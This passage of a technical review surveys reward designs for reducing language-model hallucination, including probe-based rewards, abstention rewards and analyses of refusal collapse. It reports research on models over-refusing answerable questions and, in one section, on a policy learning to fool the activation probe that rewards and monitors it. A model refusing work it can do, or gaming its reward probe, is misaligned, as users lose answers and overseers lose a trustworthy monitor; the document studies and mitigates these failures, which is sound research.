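Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by overestimating the chance that a claim is true than by underestimating it. Their reward for a long answer is +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. A claim with a 30% chance has an expected reward of −1.5, and an accurate reward model trains the policy to drop it. A reward model that puts the chance at 70% gives the claim +0.5 on average, so training makes a probable falsehood more common. If the reward model instead puts a 90% claim at 50%, the policy learns to omit something that is probably true, which makes the answer less detailed but doesn't add an error.

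Kang and colleagues trained what they call a conservative reward model, one that errs on the low side, on the model's own answers. When Llama 2 7B writes about an obscure person, most of what it invents is wrong and gets a low score. Those claims are also unfamiliar to a reward model built on Llama 2 7B, so it learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They trained their standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. GPT-3.5 has more factual knowledge, so its answers contain true claims that are unfamiliar to Llama 2, and training on these teaches the reward model to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

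FActScore supplied the labels for both reward models. Kang and colleagues thought it was too slow and expensive to use directly during online training. The Meta group's faster parallel checker has since weakened that objection.

They then trained Llama 2 7B with PPO to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots, starting from a supervised model. As subjects became less familiar, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward, but the conservative one did not. The two resulting policies stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer false ones, for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. It also stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model. Examples from the plot task suggest that it avoided false claims by leaving out specifics. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised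 model named a fictional town and assigned the actors to roles, while the policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

This is good evidence that the choice of training data for a reward model matters, but weaker evidence that overestimation is the reason. The conservative reward model was also trained on text much like the answers it would later score, while the standard one was trained on text from GPT-3.5. That similarity could have reduced both overestimates and underestimates. An experiment that kept the source of the answers fixed and changed only the direction of the reward model's errors would separate the two explanations. Kang and colleagues also tested only models specialised for a single task, and they acknowledge that their theory is less informative about partly familiar subjects.

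KLCF partly follows this approach, training its truthfulness model on claims that the same pretrained model produced. But the Baidu group rebalanced the data so that true claims outnumber false ones two to one, and left out claims for which Wikipedia had too little information. The omitted claims probably include many where the model's knowledge is weakest. By Kang and colleagues' reasoning, this could make the truthfulness model score obscure claims too highly, though the Baidu group did not test this.

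### Rewards from the model's activations

A reward model outputs its judgement. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead derives rewards from a language model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Earlier interpretability research had found that activations often contain information about whether a statement is true, even when the model's output doesn't reflect it. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract this information.

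Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google. They had the model answer prompts from a set of about 20,000 factual questions. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, then marked each checkable span in the answers as supported or hallucinated. They trained two probes on these labels, one to find the spans and another to estimate whether each is a hallucination.

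During reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't earn its reward for the original answer. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy gets a separate prompt that asks it to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write a short response. Two further probes score the responses. One estimates whether a retraction properly identifies and withdraws the error, and the other whether a correction replaces it with something true. The reward is

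$$R = p_{\text{action}} \times \text{legibility} \times \text{substance}$$

where p_action is the score from the probe for the chosen action. The original Gemma model judges the other two factors, which measure whether the response is readable and on topic. Because the factors multiply, a response can't make up for being unreadable with a high probe score.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so without a constraint a policy might only retract. Prasad and colleagues therefore added a constraint with a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, and adjusted its weight automatically during training.

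The complete system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged claim, it sampled 32 responses, chose the action by majority vote and kept the response with the highest probe score. The reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy hallucinates less in its ordinary answers | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
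| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged errors themselves | 13 |

The result depends much more on running the probes while the model writes than on sampling 32 responses per claim. With only one response per claim, the reduction was slightly smaller, mostly because the responses resolved fewer errors. When the corrections were kept out of the text, the reduction fell to 31%. The original model, before reinforcement learning, achieved a similar reduction when the probes flagged its claims and its corrections went into the text. So about half of the full system's reduction needed no reinforcement learning, and the trained policy used without the probes would give only the 10% reduction.

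The probes caught 56% of the trained policy's hallucinations. The policy corrected 22% of the ones they caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. It therefore resolved about a third of all its hallucinations, but corrected only about one in eight. Of the claims the probes flagged, 15% were supported.

The strongest argument for this kind of reward is its low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, whereas Prasad and colleagues conservatively estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The probes were also better than Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 at choosing among 256 responses, with a success rate nearly 15 points higher.

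Training had few side effects. The trained model's answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini rated them better than the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The KL divergence from the original model was 10–20% larger on unsupported text than on supported text, which suggests that training changed false statements somewhat more than true ones, but the gap varied a lot between runs.

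### Whether the policy can fool the probe

If the reward comes from a probe on the policy's own activations, the policy may learn to produce activations that score as honest on the probe while its statements remain false. The probe would then stop working both as a reward and as a monitor.

Prasad and colleagues address this by running the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the reward probes to the copy's activations. Changes to the policy's weights can therefore raise the score only by changing the text the policy writes. The legibility and substance factors make it harder to earn a high reward with strange text that happens to score well on the probes.

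The precaution appears to have worked over the 360 steps of training. The rates of successful correction and retraction, as graded by Gemini, rose, as they should if the policy was learning the task instead of exploiting the probe. The probes also selected responses equally well when run on the trained policy's activations, so users don't need to keep the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might still lead the policy to evade the probes.

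However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and tools. A policy that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes through the probes would therefore have looked successful, although the researchers also audited examples by hand.

### Confident false beliefs

A model may be confident in a false statement, perhaps because the misconception is common in its training data. Any reward that relies on the model's confidence will then favor the false statement. Confidence is still a useful guide on average. In the Baidu group's comparison, a confidence-based reward called Intuitor, which uses no outside labels, raised biography precision from 48.7% to 52.7%. KLCF reached 55.7% from the same starting model.

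All three methods use outside evidence before training to reduce this problem. In KLCF, a false belief enters the checklist only if the Wikipedia check wrongly accepts it, and training on the refuted claims teaches the truthfulness model to give such beliefs low scores. The Baidu group also points to KLCF's gains on tests that check claims against documents. But the truthfulness model has to generalise to claims that never came up during sampling, and it apparently accepts 21% of refuted claims, so it could still accept many misconceptions.

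Kang and colleagues use a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims that are unfamiliar to it. This works for invented details about obscure people. It is less suited to misconceptions, which are familiar to the model. The reward model will catch those only if its labelled examples included similar errors.

In *Features as Rewards*, the probes learn from search-based labels, and their scores match the actual error rates fairly well, but they still missed 44% of hallucinations. Some of these probably scored just short of the alarm threshold, which the researchers did not tune. Others may be false statements that look just like true ones in the model's activations. Prasad and colleagues suggest sending a claim to a verifier that uses more compute when the probe is unsure. That would help with doubtful claims, but false claims that the model confidently believes would never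 reach the verifier. Checking a random sample of the claims that the probe accepts, much as Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers, could find some of these errors with far fewer checks than verifying every claim.

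## Rewarding "I don't know"

A model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date and still be useful, but a model asked "When was she born?" must either give a date or decline to answer. The reward for short questions therefore has to assign a value to "I don't know", and that value determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing over abstaining, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates.

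A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, which is more than 0 when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.82 at λ = 4.5. Kang and colleagues used rewards of +2 and −3 for long answers, which corresponds to λ = 1.5 and gives their threshold of 0.6.

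Rewarding abstention also raises the threshold for answering. If an abstention receives a reward of *a*, the model should answer only when p exceeds (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. The binary retrieval-based reward described earlier rewards an abstention as much as a correct answer, so its threshold is 1.

Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 90% means losing 9 points for an error. They also recommend stating the threshold in each test question. One model could then score best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold is unstated, whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more depends on the penalty.

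### What ordinary rewards do to refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training on correctness alone affects a model's abstention rate. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition mathematics problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 87% of the changes had worked.

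They then trained four open models with PPO on about 40,000 ordinary problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a separate, human-labelled set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it refused 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or less.

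In a second set of runs, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training data, and models earned the reward on these problems only by answering "I don't know". The table compares the same models after ordinary training and after this mixed training.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
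| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Larger shares lowered accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on them fell from about 55% to 45%.

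The factual results probably look better than they are. Every question in that set is unanswerable (one asks where all aliens are located), so a model that refused all factual questions would score 100%. Song and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics, so nobody knows whether the model that refused 99% of these questions would still answer easy factual ones, such as what the capital of France is.

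Their reward also gives nothing for abstaining on a problem that has an answer, however hard the problem is. It therefore trains the model to detect faulty questions rather than to say "I don't know" when it can't produce the answer. Most factual questions have an answer, but which ones a model can answer correctly varies from model to model.

### TruthRL

A simple way to reward admitting ignorance is to score abstentions between correct and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in September 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the case λ = 1, for which Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same 50% threshold in *TIAR*.

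The model isn't given its probability of being right, so under GRPO it has to learn the threshold from comparisons between rollouts. The table gives the advantages in three invented groups of eight rollouts. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Rollouts in the group | Reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
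| | Ternary | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Ternary | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | Ternary | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The binary reward always gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same advantage, so the policy never learns to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly. It learns to abstain less whenever another rollout in the group is correct. In the TruthRL experiments, abstentions soon fell to almost zero under this reward.

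Under the ternary reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. A group with a correct rollout can therefore still encourage abstention, as the middle group in the table shows, although Wei and colleagues write that a single correct rollout is enough to make a group discourage it.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with β = 0.001 on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and a larger Llama model judged the answers. In the runs with retrieval, the prompt also contained documents, up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG. The averages over the four sets are below. The models abstained on almost all the remaining questions.

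| Model and reward | Correct, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Correct, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama, binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Llama, ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen, binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% |
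| Qwen, ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

The ternary reward is a small change, but it cut wrong answers by 61% to 79%. With retrieval, Llama also gave more correct answers than before training, presumably because it had learned to use the documents better.

Several more elaborate versions did no better. In one, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question beforehand and labelled the question unknown if none was correct. Abstaining on an unknown question then earned +1. This helped the binary reward, but it lowered the ternary reward's average score (correct minus wrong answers) from 25.6 to 23.2. They blame the fixed labels, which go out of date as the model improves. Extra rewards for reasoning quality did not raise the score either.

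They also varied the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give theoretical confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieval, the share of abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34% as the reward increased. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and correct answers by about 6. A reward of 0 gave the best score, but the score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours that reward.

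When a rule-based check replaced the judge model during training, the policy abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A rule that compares strings rejects many correct answers because of their wording. This makes the model seem less accurate than it is, so abstaining maximizes its expected reward.

### KARL

The 50% threshold is the same for every question and applies from the first step of training, when the model may still be bad at producing facts it knows. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes models too cautious. In their method, *KARL*, the reward for abstaining depends on an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

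The estimate comes from the eight rollouts that GRPO samples anyway. If at least one is correct, the question counts as solvable. A correct answer then earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. Unlike the fixed labels that Wei and colleagues tried, this estimate changes as the model learns.

KARL's estimate of what the model knows is generous. If the policy always attempts an answer and is right 30% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts is correct in 94% of groups. If it is right only 10% of the time, this still happens in 57% of groups. KARL therefore encourages the model to answer many questions on which TruthRL would teach it to abstain. This makes sense if training can make the model reliably recall a fact that it previously recalled 30% of the time, but otherwise the model keeps guessing.

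The estimate also gets worse as the policy abstains more. If six of the eight rollouts are abstentions, only two attempts remain, and the question the model answers correctly 30% of the time looks solvable in only 51% of groups. In the other groups, abstaining earns the reward, which leads to even fewer attempts next time. When Gao and colleagues reduced the group to four rollouts, abstentions rose from 41% to 57% and correct answers fell from 43% to 32%.

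The ternary reward can lead to a similar spiral. Early in training, many groups of rollouts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain if abstaining earns a higher reward than an error. In one of the research group's own runs with TruthRL's reward, Llama soon abstained on every question, so all rollouts earned the same reward and learning stopped. Che and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that rewards of this kind can make a model refuse everything.

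To avoid this "abstention trap", KARL trains in two stages. In the first stage, which lasts for half of training, a random half of the questions use a plain binary reward, under which groups without a correct answer have no effect. The other half use the KARL reward, to preserve the model's ability to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

Gao and colleagues trained the same two models as Wei and colleagues, but on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), without retrieval or a chain of thought. They re-ran TruthRL in this setup for comparison. They did not train on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

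| Model and method | Correct, Natural Questions | Wrong, Natural Questions | Correct, BioASQ | Wrong, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Llama, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen, binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 39.3% |
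| Qwen, TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 25.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 43.0% | 21.8% |

KARL gives more correct answers than TruthRL in every column, but also more wrong ones. Which method is better depends on λ, the weight given to a wrong answer relative to a correct one. For Llama on Natural Questions, KARL adds 7.8 points of correct answers and 5.2 of wrong ones, so it scores higher when λ is below 1.5. The break-even value is 3.4 for Llama on BioASQ, 1.2 for Qwen on BioASQ and 0.75 for Qwen on Natural Questions. KARL therefore scores higher in three of the four comparisons at λ = 1 and in none at λ = 4.5. KARL has the higher reliability score, the measure Gao and colleagues prefer, in all four comparisons, but a hospital might reasonably choose TruthRL because it gives fewer wrong answers.

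The ablations suggest that KARL's extra correct answers come mostly from early practice at answering, rather than from its estimate of what the model knows. With the KARL reward alone and no binary-reward questions, Llama got 36.0% of Natural Questions right and 14.0% wrong, close to TruthRL's results. Too much of that practice is harmful, however. When the whole first stage used the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Training on easy questions had almost the same effect.

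Other researchers have made the reward for abstaining vary more smoothly. Pan and colleagues calculate p̂, the share of attempts in a group that are correct, and add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. This term changes sign when half the attempts are correct, so it strengthens TruthRL's threshold without moving it. In single training runs, it beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets for abstention, which is weak evidence of an improvement. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, starts from a refusal reward of 1 minus an estimate of the model's ability on the question, and lowers that reward when the policy refuses more often than expected.

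### How many correct answers abstention costs

A model over-refuses when it abstains on questions it would probably have answered correctly. The accuracy figures in these papers show how many correct answers each method loses, but the loss depends on what the method is compared with. The table gives the range across models and test sets, in percentage points. It uses averages over the four test sets for Wei and colleagues' results.

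| Method | Compared with the untrained model | Compared with binary training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, original results | 6.7 gained to 4.1 lost | 5.7 to 10.3 lost |
| TruthRL, re-run by Gao and colleagues | 3.8 to 18.0 lost | 4.0 to 35.5 lost |
| KARL | 4.0 gained to 3.7 lost | 0.4 to 17.7 lost |

The papers mostly emphasise the comparison with the untrained model, which makes the results look better. Reinforcement learning also makes models better at answering, and this can hide the correct answers lost by abstaining. A comparison with binary training gives a better idea of what the same model could have answered.

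Losing some correct answers is unavoidable and even desirable. A model that abstains whenever its chance of being right is 20% gives up one correct answer for every four errors it avoids. In the original TruthRL results, the correct answers lost relative to binary training were 12% to 22% of the extra abstentions. This is well below the 50% threshold and supports the claim by Wei and colleagues that their models weren't simply overcautious.

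TruthRL looks much worse in the re-run. For Llama on BioASQ, it lost 47 correct answers for every 100 abstentions, compared with 25 for KARL. With an average so close to 50%, the model must be abstaining on many questions where its chance of being right is well above 50%. The caution also spread to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5%.

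The reward alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains. The original TruthRL experiments and the re-run used the same reward, starting models and β, yet Llama without retrieval abstained on 25% of Natural Questions in the original and 54% in the re-run. The training questions and the use of reasoning differed, and either could explain the gap.

Different rates of abstention also make the methods hard to compare, since even a model that abstains at random makes fewer errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods at equal answer rates. Its alternative to TruthRL leaves the starting model unchanged and lets it answer every question. A separate program then estimates the model's confidence in each answer and withholds the least certain ones until the answer rate matches TruthRL's.

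Averaged over three models and three question sets, the starting model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. About one in six abstentions was therefore on a question that the starting model had answered correctly. A confidence estimate that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning was equally good at identifying when to abstain, at 84.6%. TruthRL still made fewer errors at the same answer rate because its training had also made its answers more accurate.

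Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with a binary reward and fitted a probe to the trained model's activations to decide which answers to withhold. At equal answer rates, this method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin is small, but a developer can change the method's confidence threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL needs retraining. In these experiments, even retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining barely changed how often the model answered.

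## When a KL penalty fails to stop a model from refusing everything

Many of the rewards in the previous section give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a KL penalty can fail to keep a model trained this way from refusing too much, even if the starting model answers nearly every question, as most do. The penalty can fail because its effect weakens as the model stops answering.

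### The decision to answer as a gate

Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate that comes before the answer itself. The probability that the model answers is

$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where v is a score the model computes for the question. The model answers half the time at v = 0, about 88% of the time at v = 2 and about 0.1% of the time at v = −7.

Training changes v, and how much this changes the answer rate, σ(v), depends on the current value of v. The derivative is σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time.

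Suppose the model's answer, if it gives one, is correct with probability q. Answering then earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average and refusing earns 0, so the average reward is σ(v)m, where σ(v) is the probability of answering. The gradient of this average with respect to v is σ′(v)m. It approaches zero as the answer rate does, because a model that hardly ever answers gets almost no evidence about whether answering earns more reward than refusing.

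For the KL penalty, write p for the policy's probability of answering and p₀ for the reference model's. The divergence for this one decision is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Its slope as p changes is ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)). These two logarithms are the policy's score v and the reference model's score v₀, so the slope in p is v − v₀. Multiplying by σ′(v) converts it to a slope in v. The total push on v is therefore

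$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The factor σ′(v) multiplies both the reward and penalty terms in the gradient. When the model refuses almost every time, this factor makes both terms close to zero, so training can make the model start answering again only very slowly.

Che and colleagues also derive a version for whole answers, which adds a term for how far the wording has drifted from the reference model's. The penalty counts drift only in text that the policy writes. Refusing can therefore lower the penalty for a policy whose answers have changed, so the KL term may even push slightly towards refusal.

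### The price of refusing everything

A policy that always says "I don't know", like the one in the earlier example, receives only a small KL penalty. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1 nats, which gives a penalty of about 0.002 at β = 0.001.

The gain from refusing everything can be far larger than the KL penalty. With λ = 1 and answers that are right 40% of the time, a model that answers 88% of questions scores −0.18 on average. Refusing everything raises the score to 0, a gain about 80 times the penalty.

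In a model calibrated to public leaderboard scores, Che and colleagues calculate that the KL coefficient β must exceed 0.116 for total refusal to be worse than the starting policy. Even if the starting model answers 99.9% of questions, the threshold is 0.041. They give the typical range of β as 0.001 to 0.05. A larger β also preserves more of the starting model's errors.

The KL divergence in the opposite direction behaves differently:

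$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = p_0 \ln\frac{p_0}{p} + (1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$$

As p approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, because the reference model often gives answers that the policy would almost never give. The slope in v is p − p₀, which approaches −p₀ rather than zero. The table compares the upward pulls on v, before multiplying by β, when the reference model answers 88% of the time.

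| Policy's answer rate | σ′(v) | Pull from KL(π‖π_ref) | Pull from KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0089 | 0.88 |

The meanings of "forward" and "reverse" KL vary between papers, so the formulas are a safer guide. Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses KL(π‖π_ref).

Switching the direction of the KL penalty would not be enough at a small β, however. If answering loses 0.5 points on average and β is 0.001, KL(π_ref‖π) balances the reward at an answer rate of about 0.2%. The usual penalty balances it 500 units below the starting v, where the answer rate is practically zero. The 0.2% rate is much better, but few users would notice the difference.

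### Three conditions for collapse

A vanishing gradient doesn't explain why a model would refuse questions it can answer. If every question had its own independent v, each v would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is far above v₀ when answering has a higher expected reward than refusing and far below it when answering has a lower one. The factor σ′(v) would slow v's approach to that value but wouldn't change the value.

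Che and colleagues find that the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ).
- The decisions for different questions share parameters and depend on a signal with a limited range, so lowering v for hard questions also lowers it for easy ones.
- Refusing is an action that the model can take during training.

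In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse.

Suppose the model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest, and λ is 4.5. Answering everything scores −2.36 on average, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 0.15. Total refusal therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement, and training can reach it quickly by lowering the part of v that all the questions share. The remaining improvement would come from answering the easy questions, which the model now almost never attempts.

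As the model moves towards refusing everything, the average reward still appears to improve steadily, rising towards zero with a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer therefore has to track the answer rate separately, preferably on questions the starting model could answer.

A model that has collapsed into refusing everything can eventually start answering easy questions again, because the small remaining updates still favour them over hard ones. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the model must learn to separate easy questions from hard ones.

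### How GRPO can erase the chosen error penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a different problem when answers are rare. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts refuse and one gives a wrong answer. The rewards are seven zeros and one −λ, with a mean of −λ/8 and a standard deviation of λ√7/8. The advantage of the wrong answer is

$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

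The penalty λ cancels out, so a wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the developer set λ to 1 or to 9. A correct answer in its place would get +2.65. Training therefore gives errors and correct answers equal weight, as if the penalty were 1 and the confidence threshold 50%. At λ = 4.5, the developer wanted the model to answer only when it was at least 82% likely to be right, but GRPO also encourages answers when the chance is between 50% and 82%.

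This applies when the answer rate is well below 1/G, where G is the group size (12.5% for groups of eight). At higher answer rates, GRPO pushes in the direction the developer intended, although raising an already large penalty hardly strengthens the push. For questions in the 50–82% band, these opposing effects can hold the answer rate near 1/G, whatever the penalty.

When the answer rate is 0.1%, all eight rollouts refuse in 99.2% of groups, and the rewards in those groups contribute nothing to the policy update. DAPO discards such groups and samples new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that the expected effect of the reward per rollout stays the same, so the collapse takes as many rollouts as before. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, keeps the chosen penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

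### The collapse in Qwen models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They built the training set so that the model was right 15–35% of the time on 80% of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. They set λ to 4.5, so answering everything would lose points. They restricted the first token to either answer or refuse, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model. Their training method omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the division could not have caused the result.

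The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was below 0.00002 after 8,000 steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so training had not erased the facts.

They also repeated each run with the same KL penalty and random choices, but ignored the rewards on the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 throughout. This is strong evidence that the penalties for errors on hard questions had made the models stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and a KL gradient below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on a fixed set of test prompts, while the control run's reward gradient was 108.

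In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the collapse partly reversed. This model refused more often to begin with, answering only 51% of its answerable questions when it was allowed to refuse. Its gate had collapsed by step 10, and the median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 by about step 7,900, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within the first ten steps.

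Early stopping would not help much with a collapse this fast, and few developers would keep training for thousands of steps hoping for a recovery.

### Whether it happens in ordinary training

The Qwen experiments used one family of models, short questions and training mixtures that Che and colleagues built to meet their conditions. The two-token gate is also artificial, and they did not test refusals in free text.

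*KARL*, by Gao and colleagues, fills some of these gaps with the run in which Llama-3.1-8B came to refuse everything. That run used ordinary Google questions, free-text refusals, λ = 1 and β = 0.001. The first condition was probably met, since the starting model gave more wrong answers than correct ones on test questions from the same dataset. The model came to refuse everything with the smallest batches, of 64. With batches of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early but less severely. Smaller batches make updates noisier and give more of them per pass through the data, and either could explain the difference.

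TruthRL uses the same reward, and neither its models nor those of Pan and colleagues collapsed. Che and colleagues point out that both methods set λ to 1, so GRPO's effective penalty matches the intended one. They also suggest that curated data or retrieved documents may have made answering earn more reward on average than refusing. TruthRL's figures don't fit this second explanation very well. Even with retrieval, Llama started with more wrong answers than correct ones across the test sets, although the training questions may have been easier. The model's improvement during training may matter more, since with retrieval a reward for correctness alone brought Llama to just over half correct. TruthRL's models also reasoned before deciding whether to answer, which could help them separate easy questions from hard ones.

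*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) provides more evidence that collapse is avoidable. They used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, with penalties (λ) from 0 to 20. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model refused far more hard puzzles than easy ones. At λ = 10, the model refused 97% of easy puzzles by about step 80, but only 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it refused everything.

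These results broadly fit the theory. A model trained without an error penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right, so answering everything would lose points at λ = 10 or 20 but not at 1 or 2. The quick recovery at λ = 10 suggests the model could tell easy puzzles from hard ones quite well. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised refusals from near zero to 34%, but the model did not collapse into refusing everything.

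Training a model to refuse can therefore work, but the outcome depends on the penalty, the mix of questions and how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. A developer can't be sure of these in advance.

### Answering every question and reporting a confidence

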